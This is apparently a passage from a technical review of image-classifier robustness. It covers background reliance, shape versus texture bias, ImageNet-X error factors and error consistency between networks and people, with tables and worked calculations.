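For 87.5% of objects, at least one of the backgrounds tried made the network answer with the background's class. This figure measures vulnerability to an attacker who can try many backgrounds, and it would rise with the number available. But even one background can fool the network often. The most effective insect background made it classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

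More accurate ImageNet models were better at guessing the class from the background alone, but their accuracy tended to differ less between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. A network can get more information from a background shown alone and still rely on the object when one is present, so background-only accuracy is a poor measure of how easily a background will mislead it.

Training on Mixed-Rand pictures reduced the accuracy gap between the two mixed versions the most, almost to zero. It raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original photographs. Adversarial training did not help, which fits the low RFS of adversarially trained networks on RIVAL10.

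### Background errors in CLIP

When a classifier mislabels an image with a new background, the background may not be the cause. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to find the cause of each error in 18 CLIP-style models, which choose the label whose text best matches the image.

They first sort an image's patches into groups with similar internal descriptions, so that one group might cover a bird and another the water. Then they block attention to one group at a time in every layer of the transformer. If $s$ is the similarity between the image and a label's text, and $s_k$ the similarity with group $k$ blocked, the importance of the group is

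$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

Nothing black or noisy enters the picture, so the method avoids the false evidence that black squares gave ResNet-50 in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

For each misclassified image, Agarwal and colleagues compute how important each group is for the wrong label and compare the resulting map with an automatically drawn outline of the object. They attribute the error to the foreground or the background depending on the overlap. For foreground errors, they use a language model to judge whether the wrong class looks like the right one, as a siamang looks like a chimpanzee.

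They applied this to CounterAnimals, a test of background reliance that divides animal photographs into an easy and a hard set. The hard set is meant to be harder because of its unusual backgrounds. CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. But background errors made up only 6.2% of the mistakes on the easy set and 7.3% on the hard set, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of all images in each. On this count, backgrounds explain roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Confusion between similar classes was much more common, at 60% of the errors.

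The count probably misses some errors caused by the background. Suppose a network calls a swan in a kitchen a goose because there is no water to make "swan" more likely. The evidence for "goose" is all on the bird, so the method would record a foreground error, even though the change of background caused it. Tests that measure only accuracy can also miss a correct label that depends on the background. CLIP, for example, correctly labelled a water ouzel mainly from the surrounding water.

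For a controlled test, Agarwal and colleagues had an image generator place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 kinds of background, then changed the object's size, orientation and other properties. The table shows results for one model, a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B. The table's last column multiplies the error rate by the share of background errors.

| Change, in addition to the new background | Accuracy | Background errors, share of errors | Background errors, share of all images |
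|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| Vertical flip | 48.3% | 15.2% | 7.9% |
| New viewpoint | 30.3% | 17.1% | 11.9% |
| Smaller object | 32.6% | 30.2% | 20.4% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a new viewpoint lowers accuracy without making classifiers rely much more on the background, because background errors hardly rise as a share of all errors. As a share of all images, however, background errors double. Shrinking the object affects both shares much more.

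Larger models were more accurate but not clearly less dependent on backgrounds. Among three models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on the new backgrounds rose from 59.7% for ViT-L/14 to 61.6% for the much larger ViT-bigG, while background errors stayed at 6.8% of all images. When the objects were smaller, background errors fell modestly with model size, from 24.8% to 21.7%.

The evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that smaller patches consistently help. With DataComp training, background errors made up 14.2% of all errors for ViT-B/16 and 23.6% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 also received larger images. OpenAI's original models received images of the same size, and the order was reversed, with 15.6% for ViT-B/16 and 14.0% for ViT-B/32. In that pair, smaller patches helped only when the object was small. As on RIVAL10, large patches are also more likely to straddle the object's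 outline, which makes the map less reliable.

The generated pictures have no equivalent of Mixed-Same. ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average when the background changed, but some of that loss may come from changes the generator made to the object. Losses ranged from almost nothing to more than 50 points, depending on the class.

### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

Texture is part of the object, unlike a background, but a network that depends on it can fail when the object's texture changes and its shape does not. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another. ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% on the original photograph, but its top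 answer on the repainted one was "Indian elephant", at 64%.

They made 1,280 such cue-conflict images from 16 everyday categories, using only objects and textures that all four of their CNNs had recognised separately. People and networks saw the same images and chose one category. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

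The formula ignores answers that match neither cue. A network with 15 shape answers, 45 texture answers and 40 others has a shape bias of 25%, and so does one with 5, 15 and 80. The omission matters because people and networks each had difficulty recognising a substantial fraction of the images.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among the CNNs, it was 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

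Geirhos and colleagues traced this difference mainly to the training images. A network limited to windows of 9 by 9 pixels still reached a top-five accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, so ImageNet does not force a network to learn the overall shape of objects. On Stylized-ImageNet, which lacks the original textures, such a network reached only 10.0%, even after training on those images. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, with no change to its architecture, had a shape bias of 81%.

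### Measuring the two cues separately

*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* avoids the conflict by making two versions of each photograph. One smooths surfaces while keeping edges, which removes most of the texture. The other divides the image into 32 irregular cells and fills each with a random piece of the same photograph, which destroys the shape. Let $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ be a network's accuracy on the shape version and the texture version, and let $s$ and $t$ be the averages of these accuracies over all the tested networks. The cue-decomposition shape bias is

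$$S_{cd} = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}$$

The table compares it with the cue-conflict score for some of the 43 models. The last column is the average accuracy under noise, contrast changes and three other corruptions.

| Network | Type | Cue-conflict shape bias | $S_{cd}$ | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CNN | 12.4% | 0.304 | 51.0% |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 18.1% | 0.363 | 66.5% |
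| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 34.8% | 0.563 | 78.4% |
| RegNetY | CNN | 45.6% | 0.546 | 70.8% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 32.1% | 0.527 | 72.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 45.5% | 0.528 | 73.0% |
| EVA02-L | Transformer | 54.2% | 0.581 | 80.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | CNN, images with text | 24.6% | 0.537 | 63.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Transformer, images with text | 56.4% | 0.611 | 69.6% |
| FLAVA | Transformer, images with text | 53.0% | 0.649 | 66.6% |

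Transformers usually have a higher shape bias than CNNs, but the groups overlap. In the cue-conflict test, RegNetY matches ViT-B/16, and ConvNeXt-L scores higher than Swin-B. Every network in the table is far below the human score of 95.9%.

The two measures rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.905. This supports the cue-conflict ranking, but it doesn't show that a particular network relies more on texture than on shape. Dividing by $s$ and $t$ sets 0.5 to the balance of the average network in the comparison, so adding other models could change a network's label from "texture-biased" to "shape-biased". The raw accuracies also don't show which cue a network relies on more, because they depend on how thoroughly the editing removes each cue.

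Being able to use both shape and texture appears to matter more for robustness than preferring shape. The same study measures how well a network manages with either cue alone by averaging $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ and dividing by accuracy on the original images. This score had a rank correlation of 0.951 with accuracy under corruption, compared with 0.793 for cue-conflict shape bias. For example, ResNet-101 and FLAVA have nearly the same accuracy under corruption, although their shape biases are 18% and 53%.

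### The case against texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test itself. Style transfer copies colours and small contours from the second image along with its texture. It also spreads the second image over the whole picture, including the background, while the first object's shape appears only once, so a CNN that pools evidence over all positions will receive more evidence for the texture class. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

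Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. They cut images into 9 pieces and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, did the same with 36 pieces to disrupt local shape, smoothed images to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people classified the same images by choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the intact ones.

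| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
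| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape hurt every network most, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. They found the same order for 88% of ImageNet's classes. The exceptions included corn, zebra and stone wall, which have distinctive textures.

Training again had a large effect. A modern training recipe raised ResNet-50 from 27.6% to 61.8% on the 36-piece images, close to the 63.6% of ViT, which has more than three times as many parameters. Architecture or size may still matter, because EfficientNet scored only 24.0% with a modern recipe.

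The comparison between cues is less reliable because the edits differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while cutting an image into 36 pieces and shuffling them left 18% of the shape. A network that used both cues equally would therefore lose more from shuffling. Their measurements also leave out the false edges that shuffling adds, because the texture score is capped at the level of the original image.

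When texture was reduced, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost about 2%. The network may therefore depend on texture much more than people do, even if it depends more on local shape than on texture.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count any pattern that repeats across a region, so a picture full of bottles has a "bottle texture". Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of those bottles as local shape. Both studies suggest that the older ResNet-50 depends heavily on small-scale detail, and neither suggests that it needs an object's complete outline.

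The cues a convolutional network uses also depend on the subject of the images, so the architecture alone does not determine them. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, reducing texture hurt performance much more than it did for everyday photographs. Removing colour substantially hurt performance on most of the medical datasets.

### How choice and removal can disagree

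A cue-conflict test measures which cue is stronger when they disagree, while a removal test checks whether the remaining cues are enough to classify the image. To see why the results can differ, suppose that a network adds up the evidence for each class and returns the class with the highest total. Suppose also that the strongest wrong class always has 1 point of evidence from other sources.

| | Network A | Network B |
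|---|---|---|
| Evidence from shape | 2 | 0.9 |
| Evidence from texture | 3 | 0.6 |
| Intact image | 5 against 1: right | 1.5 against 1: right |
| Texture removed | 2 against 1: right | 0.9 against 1: wrong |
| Shape removed | 3 against 1: right | 0.6 against 1: wrong |
| Shape and texture in conflict | Texture wins, 3 to 2 | A third class wins with 1 |

Network A has a shape bias of 0% but loses no accuracy when texture is removed, because shape alone is enough. Network B needs both cues on these images. On easier images, where the strongest wrong class scores only 0.8, it chooses the shape class when the cues conflict, because shape scores 0.9 and texture 0.6. The formula leaves out the harder images, so Network B has a shape bias of 100% even though it fails on those images when texture is removed.

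The original ResNet-50 somewhat resembles Network A. It usually classified images by texture when it conflicted with shape, but kept about 80% of its accuracy when smoothing weakened the texture. The conflict test is more relevant for a model that will be used on objects with misleading surfaces, such as a car painted with leaves, while the removal test is closer to the problem of recognizing blurred or distant objects, where texture is missing.

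Among background tests, Mixed-Next pairs the object with a conflicting background, while Only-FG removes the background. A network that can recognise objects without a background could do well on Only-FG but badly on Mixed-Next, because a strong background outweighs the object in its prediction.

### When context helps and when it misleads

Using a peripheral cue is not a mistake in itself. If the object's appearance $o$ and its context $c$ are independent once the class $y$ is known, the best way to combine them is

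$$P(y \mid o, c) \propto P(o \mid y)\,P(y \mid c)$$

Context sets the initial odds that an object is present, and the object's appearance then changes them. Suppose a keyboard is present in half of the desk pictures with a monitor and in 5% of those without one. If a blurred shape is four times as likely to appear when there is a keyboard, then seeing that shape makes the probability of a keyboard 80% with a monitor and 17% without one. If the keyboard is sharp enough to make the ratio 1,000 to 1, the probability is above 98% either way. Context, when used well, therefore makes a large difference for unclear objects and almost none for clear ones.

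In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) erased single objects from everyday scenes and filled the holes with generated background. The network they tested often gave context too much weight. It often failed to recognise a keyboard without a monitor nearby. For 34% of the objects tested, the network gave the object a higher score after the object itself was erased than after some accompanying object was erased.

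Adding such edited images to the training data, with a penalty for scores in the wrong order, reduced this figure to 25%. Average precision stayed at 0.60 on ordinary images and rose from 0.50 to 0.52 on photographs of objects in unusual settings. The change apparently made the network less dependent on context without making it worse at the usual task.

Even a well-weighted cue becomes harmful when $P(y \mid c)$ changes between training and use. Water is good evidence for a ship in holiday photographs but poor evidence in a shipyard, where many ships are on land. Mixed-Rand is an extreme case because its backgrounds carry no information about the class, so the best policy is to ignore them. A low score on Mixed-Rand is concerning if objects are expected to appear in unfamiliar places. It matters less for a fixed camera that always sees the same scene, unless the camera must detect the rare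 object that doesn't belong there.

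## Errors by kind of image variation: ImageNet-X

Tests with swapped backgrounds or conflicting textures examine a cue that the experimenter chose in advance. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) instead uses unedited photographs. People described how each of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs differs from typical photographs of its class, and the researchers checked which differences were unusually common among the photographs that classifiers got wrong. They compared the errors of about 2,200 models this way.

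### Sixteen ways to differ

A trained annotator compared each photograph with three typical images of its class and marked which of sixteen listed factors set it apart. These were the three images that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. The annotator also described the main difference in a few words.

| Factor | How the image differs | Images marked | Images with it as top factor |
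|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Different pose or position in the image | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | Different background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Pattern | Different pattern, such as stripes | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Colour | Different colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Subcategory | A distinct type or breed within the class | 3,606 | 586 |
| Smaller | Object fills only a small part of the image | 2,866 | 1,449 |
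| Shape | Different shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| Multiple objects | Another prominent object is present | 1,837 | 41 |
| Partial view | Edge of the image cuts off part of the object | 1,504 | 640 |
| Texture | Different surface, as on a shorn sheep | 878 | 283 |
| Style | Different medium, such as a sketch | 574 | 44 |
| Darker | Darker lighting | 515 | 123 |
| Larger | Object dominates the image | 390 | 151 |
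| Object blocking | Another object hides part of it | 219 | 80 |
| Person blocking | A person hides part of it | 105 | 60 |
| Brighter | Brighter lighting | 95 | 45 |

Annotators marked pose in 80% of the images, so that mark does little to distinguish one image from another. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore picked one top factor per image. They used a language model to turn the annotator's description and the names of the marked factors into vectors, then chose the factor whose vector was most similar to the description's.

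This makes the result depend on the annotators' wording. Only 41 of the 1,837 images marked for multiple objects kept that factor, perhaps because annotators who saw a second object named it instead of using the word "object".

### The error ratio

The error ratio compares a model's error rate on images with factor $f$ with its error rate on all images:

$$\text{error ratio}(f) = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy}(f)}{1 - \text{accuracy}} = \frac{P(f \mid \text{error})}{P(f)}$$

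The second form, which follows from Bayes' rule, is the factor's frequency among the errors divided by its frequency among all images. A model with the same error rate on every kind of image would have a ratio of 1 for every factor.

A ViT with 84% accuracy gets 16% of all images wrong. If its error ratio for a factor is 2.1, it gets 2.1 × 16% ≈ 34% of the images with that factor wrong, so it is about 66% accurate on them. The ratio cannot exceed 1/0.16 = 6.25 for this model, and the limit is lower for less accurate models (about 3 at 67% accuracy).

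If every image has exactly one top factor, the average of the ratios, weighted by each factor's frequency, is always 1. Pose and background are the top factors for nearly two thirds of the images, so their ratios can't both be high. A low ratio for pose only means that images that differ mainly in pose are easier than the average test image. When Agarwal and colleagues generated new viewpoints, a CLIP model's accuracy fell by half.

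### Weak points of one ViT

The ViT with 84% accuracy did worst on texture, occlusion and subcategory, with error ratios between 2.02 and 2.11. It did well on pose, pattern, brightness and partial views.

These estimates are uncertain for the rarer factors. For a ratio of 2.1, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 2.4 with the 283 texture images, and about 1.4 to 2.7 with the 80 images for object blocking. The order of the three weakest factors therefore means little.

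Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also sorted ImageNet's classes into 17 broad groups and found that the ViT's weak points differed between them. Occlusion was a weak point for vessels, with ratios of 3.0 to 3.6, and for snakes. For commodities such as clothes and household appliances, errors were associated with style, darkness and texture. For dogs, the ViT had trouble with distinct breeds and pictures with several objects, but little trouble with unusual poses.

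Some of these differences must be due to chance. The ratio for dark pictures of vessels was about 0, so the ViT made almost no errors on them. But only 123 images in the whole test set have darkness as their top factor, an average of about seven for each of the 17 groups.

### The same weak factors in 2,200 models

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found similar error ratios in models trained on ImageNet alone, models trained on more data, self-supervised models (which learn without labels) and models trained with robustness methods such as CutMix and AutoAugment. This main result counts against the idea that each architecture has a distinctive error pattern. Across 209 models, overall accuracy predicted accuracy on each factor well. Most of these models remained weak on subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects and shape, even as their overall accuracy improved.

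Larger training sets raised accuracy across the factors, but the robustness methods did not significantly improve it. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues concluded that researchers should focus on data and augmentation and give less weight to architecture.

ResNet-50 and ViT had their highest error ratios on much the same factors, including texture, where the ratio was 2.48 for ResNet-50 and 2.1 for ViT. Models with similar ratios can still differ widely in accuracy. If ResNet-50 has its usual overall accuracy of about 76%, it classifies only 40% of the texture images correctly, compared with 66% for ViT.

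The overall result had a few exceptions. Self-supervised models did slightly better on seven factors, including texture, subcategory and object blocking, and models trained on more data did better when a person blocked the object. The biggest reported gap was on images with multiple objects, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio of 2.03 and SimCLR, which has the same architecture but was trained without labels, had 1.22. But one extra error among those 41 images raises ResNet-50's ratio by 0.1, so the gap could come from about eight images. Two transformers, ViT (trained with labels) and DINO (trained without them), had very similar ratios.

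### Side effects of augmentation

To isolate the effect of augmentation, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, changing only the random seed and the strength of one augmentation at a time. Each run lasted 80 epochs and used the same optimizer and image order.

| Augmentation | Strongest setting | Ratio fell for | Ratio rose for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | Crops as small as 8% of the image | Pose, partial view, pattern | Subcategory |
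| Colour jitter | Altered colours in 80% of images, grey in 50%, partly inverted brightness in 30% | Colour, brightness | Pose |
| Gaussian blur | Blur with a standard deviation of 3.6 pixels | Texture, subcategory | Pose |

ImageNet-X gives the sizes of these effects only as curves, and the caption beside the curves partly contradicts the text. The caption lists smaller objects and background, not subcategory, as the factors that cropping made worse, and colour, not texture, as a benefit of blur.

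The error ratio for pose can rise even when accuracy on pose images stays the same, which could explain why Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found, to their surprise, that colour jitter hurts robustness to pose. Suppose a network gets 24% of images wrong, whatever their top factor, and colour is the top factor for one image in eight. If colour jitter cuts the error on those images to 16%, the overall error falls to 23%. The ratio for pose then rises from 1 to 24/23 = 1.04, although the error on pose images is still 24%. Because the weighted average of the ratios is always 1, when one factor's ratio falls, at least one other must rise. Only the error rates on pose images could show whether colour jitter makes the network less accurate on them.

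### ConvNeXt and CLIP

Most of the 209 models in the plot were convolutional, so the plot is only weak evidence about transformers. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) made a better-matched comparison between ConvNeXt and ViT, which had almost equal accuracy within each type of training. The table gives each model's error ratio, which appears to be an average over the sixteen factors. The last column converts this ratio into percentage points above the model's overall error rate.

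| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Error ratio | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Labels | 85.5% | 1.43 | 6.2 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 85.5% | 1.45 | 6.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP | 66.3% | 1.23 | 7.8 |
| ViT-B | CLIP | 67.0% | 1.19 | 6.3 |
| ConvNeXt, largest | Labels | 87.0% | 1.50 | 6.5 |
| ViT-H | Labels | 87.2% | 1.50 | 6.4 |
| ConvNeXt, largest | CLIP | 78.6% | 1.32 | 6.8 |
| ViT-H | CLIP | 77.3% | 1.31 | 7.0 |

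Architecture again made little difference. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B differed only on style and person blocking when trained with supervision, and only on style, darkness and multiple objects when trained with CLIP. Each of these is rarely the top factor for an image.

Vishniakov and colleagues concluded that CLIP models make fewer errors relative to their accuracy, probably because their training data is more diverse. The last column makes this less impressive, since CLIP models have lower ratios mainly because they make more errors overall, which enlarges the denominator. In percentage points, the marked factors raise the error rate of both kinds of model by about the same amount.

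A fairer method compares a model's accuracy on each factor with that of other models with the same overall accuracy. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) did this for 84 CLIP models and 127 models trained without text, using the ten factors with enough images. CLIP models did better than expected on subcategory, smaller and larger objects, colour, shape and texture, but worse on pose and partial view, so training can change the error pattern.

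CLIP models trained on LAION images did better on shape, while those trained on WIT, OpenAI's own collection, did better on pose and background. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend, which suggests that the difference comes from the kind of images rather than their number. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet improved it on pattern and partial view but made it worse on texture and larger objects.

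Vishniakov and colleagues found that texture was the hardest factor for all four of their main models and took this as a sign of texture bias. The error ratio alone does not establish texture bias, because a shorn sheep is unusual in ways that could also mislead a classifier that relied on shape. In their cue-conflict tests, shape bias rose from 35% in the smallest supervised ViT to 57% in the largest, while the average error ratio went from 1.46 to 1.50.

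### A different list of factors

Whether models look alike also depends on which factors people annotate. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 test images and marked new attributes, including renditions, such as toys and drawings, and objects that can only be identified by reading text in the picture. The table converts their accuracies into error ratios for images that show a single ImageNet class, scored with the corrected labels.

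| Model | Type | Accuracy | Ratio, renditions | Ratio, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | CNN | 88.8% | 1.87 | 1.60 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | CNN | 90.8% | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| DINOv3 | Transformer, self-supervised | 89.0% | 1.66 | 0.89 |
| EVA-02 | Transformer | 91.5% | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| SigLIP2 | Transformer, images with text | 89.1% | 1.39 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 77.9% | 1.10 | 0.57 |

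EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP2 differ by 0.3 points in accuracy, yet text makes errors 60% more likely for EfficientNetV2 and 68% less likely for SigLIP2. With 284 text images, this gap is too large to be chance. Both CNNs do badly on text and all three transformers do well, but the models also differ in their training. Volkov and colleagues attribute the advantage to learning from images paired with language, which seems a more likely cause than attention.

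ImageNet-X likewise has no factor for noise, blur or JPEG compression. Malik and colleagues found large differences between architectures on noise, which a test without noisy images could not have revealed.

### Why the weak factors might be the same

The photographs in ImageNet-X come from the ordinary test set, so they involve no distribution shift. A background counts as unusual if it differs from those of the three typical images, even if it suits the object. Good results on the background factor therefore do not contradict the large drops in accuracy that Xiao and colleagues measured when they pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes.

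Selecting the typical images with ResNet-50 adds another bias, since using another network might have led to a different selection. The 115 models more accurate than ResNet-50 classified 99.4% of the selected images correctly. The images are therefore easy for other models too, but this doesn't show that using those models would have led to the same selection.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used an earlier set of corrected labels to check how often ImageNet's original labels were right for each factor. The original labels were wrong on the same factors as the best models. Volkov and colleagues have since found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. If 24% of the labels on texture images were wrong, a classifier that always recognised the object would still have an error ratio of 2 on texture.

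Label errors could easily cluster in certain factors, because annotators compared each photograph with typical images of its labelled class. A mislabelled object would tend to differ from those images in shape or texture, or look like an odd subcategory, and these are among the factors on which nearly all models do badly. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found wrong labels on 61% of the images that 66 classifiers all missed. ImageNet-X and the new labels cover the same photographs, so researchers could remove the mislabelled ones and recompute the ratios.

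The factors are also spread unevenly across the classes. For example, clothes and appliances vary more in pattern and colour, and dogs vary more in pose. A factor that mostly occurs in difficult classes will have a high ratio even if it causes no errors itself.

### Accuracy class by class

Errors grouped by class are also similar across architectures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the accuracy of different networks on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The cosine similarity between any two networks' class accuracies was above 0.88, and it reached 0.95 for Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt.

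Whether this is impressive depends on what they compared, which they describe only as class-wise accuracies. For two networks with mean accuracy $m$, standard deviation $s$ across classes and correlation $r$, the cosine similarity of the raw accuracies is

$$\cos = \frac{m^2 + r s^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

With a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 15 points, this gives 0.96 even if the networks' strong and weak classes are unrelated ($r = 0$). A value of 0.88 would then be no evidence of similarity.

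However, Benz and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.64 between two networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that such networks classify almost perfectly. Raw accuracies near 100% would give a similarity above 0.99, so they must have subtracted each network's mean accuracy first, as they did in the accompanying plots. The cosine similarity then equals the ordinary correlation, and a correlation of 0.88 means that the networks largely agree on which classes are hard.

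Benz and colleagues attribute the weak classes that networks share mainly to resemblance between classes, such as cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. Wrong labels probably also raise the correlation between networks' per-class accuracies, because they lower every network's accuracy on the same classes. The networks that Benz and colleagues name are all convolutional, so the result does not cover transformers.

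Training can still change how errors are spread over classes. Giving more weight to the weakest CIFAR-10 classes during training brought the worst class from 9 points below the mean to less than 3 points below it, but overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 91.1%. Corruption also changes the pattern. Cats were usually the hardest class on clean images, but dogs were the hardest under most corruptions, and with Gaussian noise the network labelled many images of other classes as frogs.

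## Whether two classifiers fail on the same images

Many networks are weak on the same kinds of image and on the same classes, but they may still miss different images within each kind. Two networks could each get half of ImageNet-X's texture images wrong without missing any of the same ones. To measure how much the errors overlap, researchers compare the networks' answers image by image and correct for the overlap expected by chance given the two accuracies.

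### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency (EC) for this purpose. It is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. Two classifiers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of images on which they agree, and $c_{exp}$ the share on which two independent classifiers with the same accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would agree. Then

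$$\mathrm{EC} = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

An EC of 1 means that the classifiers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they agree less often than that. Suppose network A gets 80% of 1,000 images right, network B gets 70% right, and both are right on 620.

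| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 620 | 180 | 800 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

They agree on 620 + 120 = 740 images, so $c_{obs}$ is 0.74. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so EC is 0.12 / 0.38 = 0.32. Counting disagreements gives the same result. A and B disagree on 260 images, 32% fewer than the 380 expected from independent classifiers.

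If two models are each 70% accurate and their errors are independent, we expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 58% of images. If they miss the same 30 out of 100 images, their error consistency (EC) is 1. If they share only five misses, they are both right or both wrong on just 50 images, and EC is -0.19.

EC does not depend on which wrong label a classifier gives, so two different wrong labels for the same image count as agreement. A high EC also does not prove that two classifiers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same list by different steps. Images that are mislabeled or hard for any classifier also raise EC between networks that may have little else in common.

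### Why unequal accuracies limit EC

In the example, A has 100 more right answers than B, so the two must disagree on at least 100 images. They come closest to full agreement when A is right on all 700 images that B gets right. Agreement is then 0.90, and EC is 0.28 / 0.38 = 0.74. If $p_1$ is the higher accuracy, the highest possible value is

$$\mathrm{EC}_{max} = \frac{2p_2(1 - p_1)}{p_1 + p_2 - 2p_1p_2}$$

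| Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Highest possible EC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.12 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 70% | 0 |

In the last row, A is perfect, so the two classifiers agree on exactly the 70% of images that B gets right. Chance agreement is also 70%, because 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7, so EC is 0 whichever images B misses. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any accuracy of B below 100%. If both classifiers are perfect, the formula divides by zero and EC is undefined.

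EC also has a lower limit. A and B must both be right on at least 500 images, so their EC cannot fall below -0.32. An EC of -1 is possible only if both classifiers have an accuracy of 50%. A low EC can therefore mean that different images are hard for the two classifiers, or that one classifier is much more accurate than the other. Reporting both accuracies next to the EC lets readers tell which explanation is possible.

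### Sixteen CNNs and ten people

Geirhos and colleagues applied EC to sixteen CNNs trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to ResNet-152. They reused the cue-conflict images from the 2018 texture experiment, along with line drawings of object edges and black silhouettes. Ten people had seen each image for a fifth of a second and then picked one of 16 categories. On the cue-conflict images, an answer counted as correct if it matched the shape.

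In all three tests, the CNNs agreed with each other more than people did. The highest EC was 0.79, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which connect their layers differently and have 121 and 18 layers. CNNs from the same family agreed somewhat more on average, but agreement was high across families too. Geirhos and colleagues noted that combining such networks may therefore help less than hoped.

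People's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the picture, such as fatigue or a slip of the hand, whereas a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image every time. This variation would lower EC between people even if they all recognised objects in the same way, so the higher agreement among CNNs doesn't show that people differ more than CNNs in how they recognise objects.

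Agreement between CNNs and people was much lower. On the cue-conflict images, the average EC was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very probably use different strategies. However, the accuracies they list make the size of this gap hard to interpret. The last column below gives the ceiling calculated from those accuracies.

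| Images | Number | Average person | ResNet-50 | Highest possible EC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 1,280 | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Edges | 160 | 87% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 160 | 75% | 54% | 0.55 |

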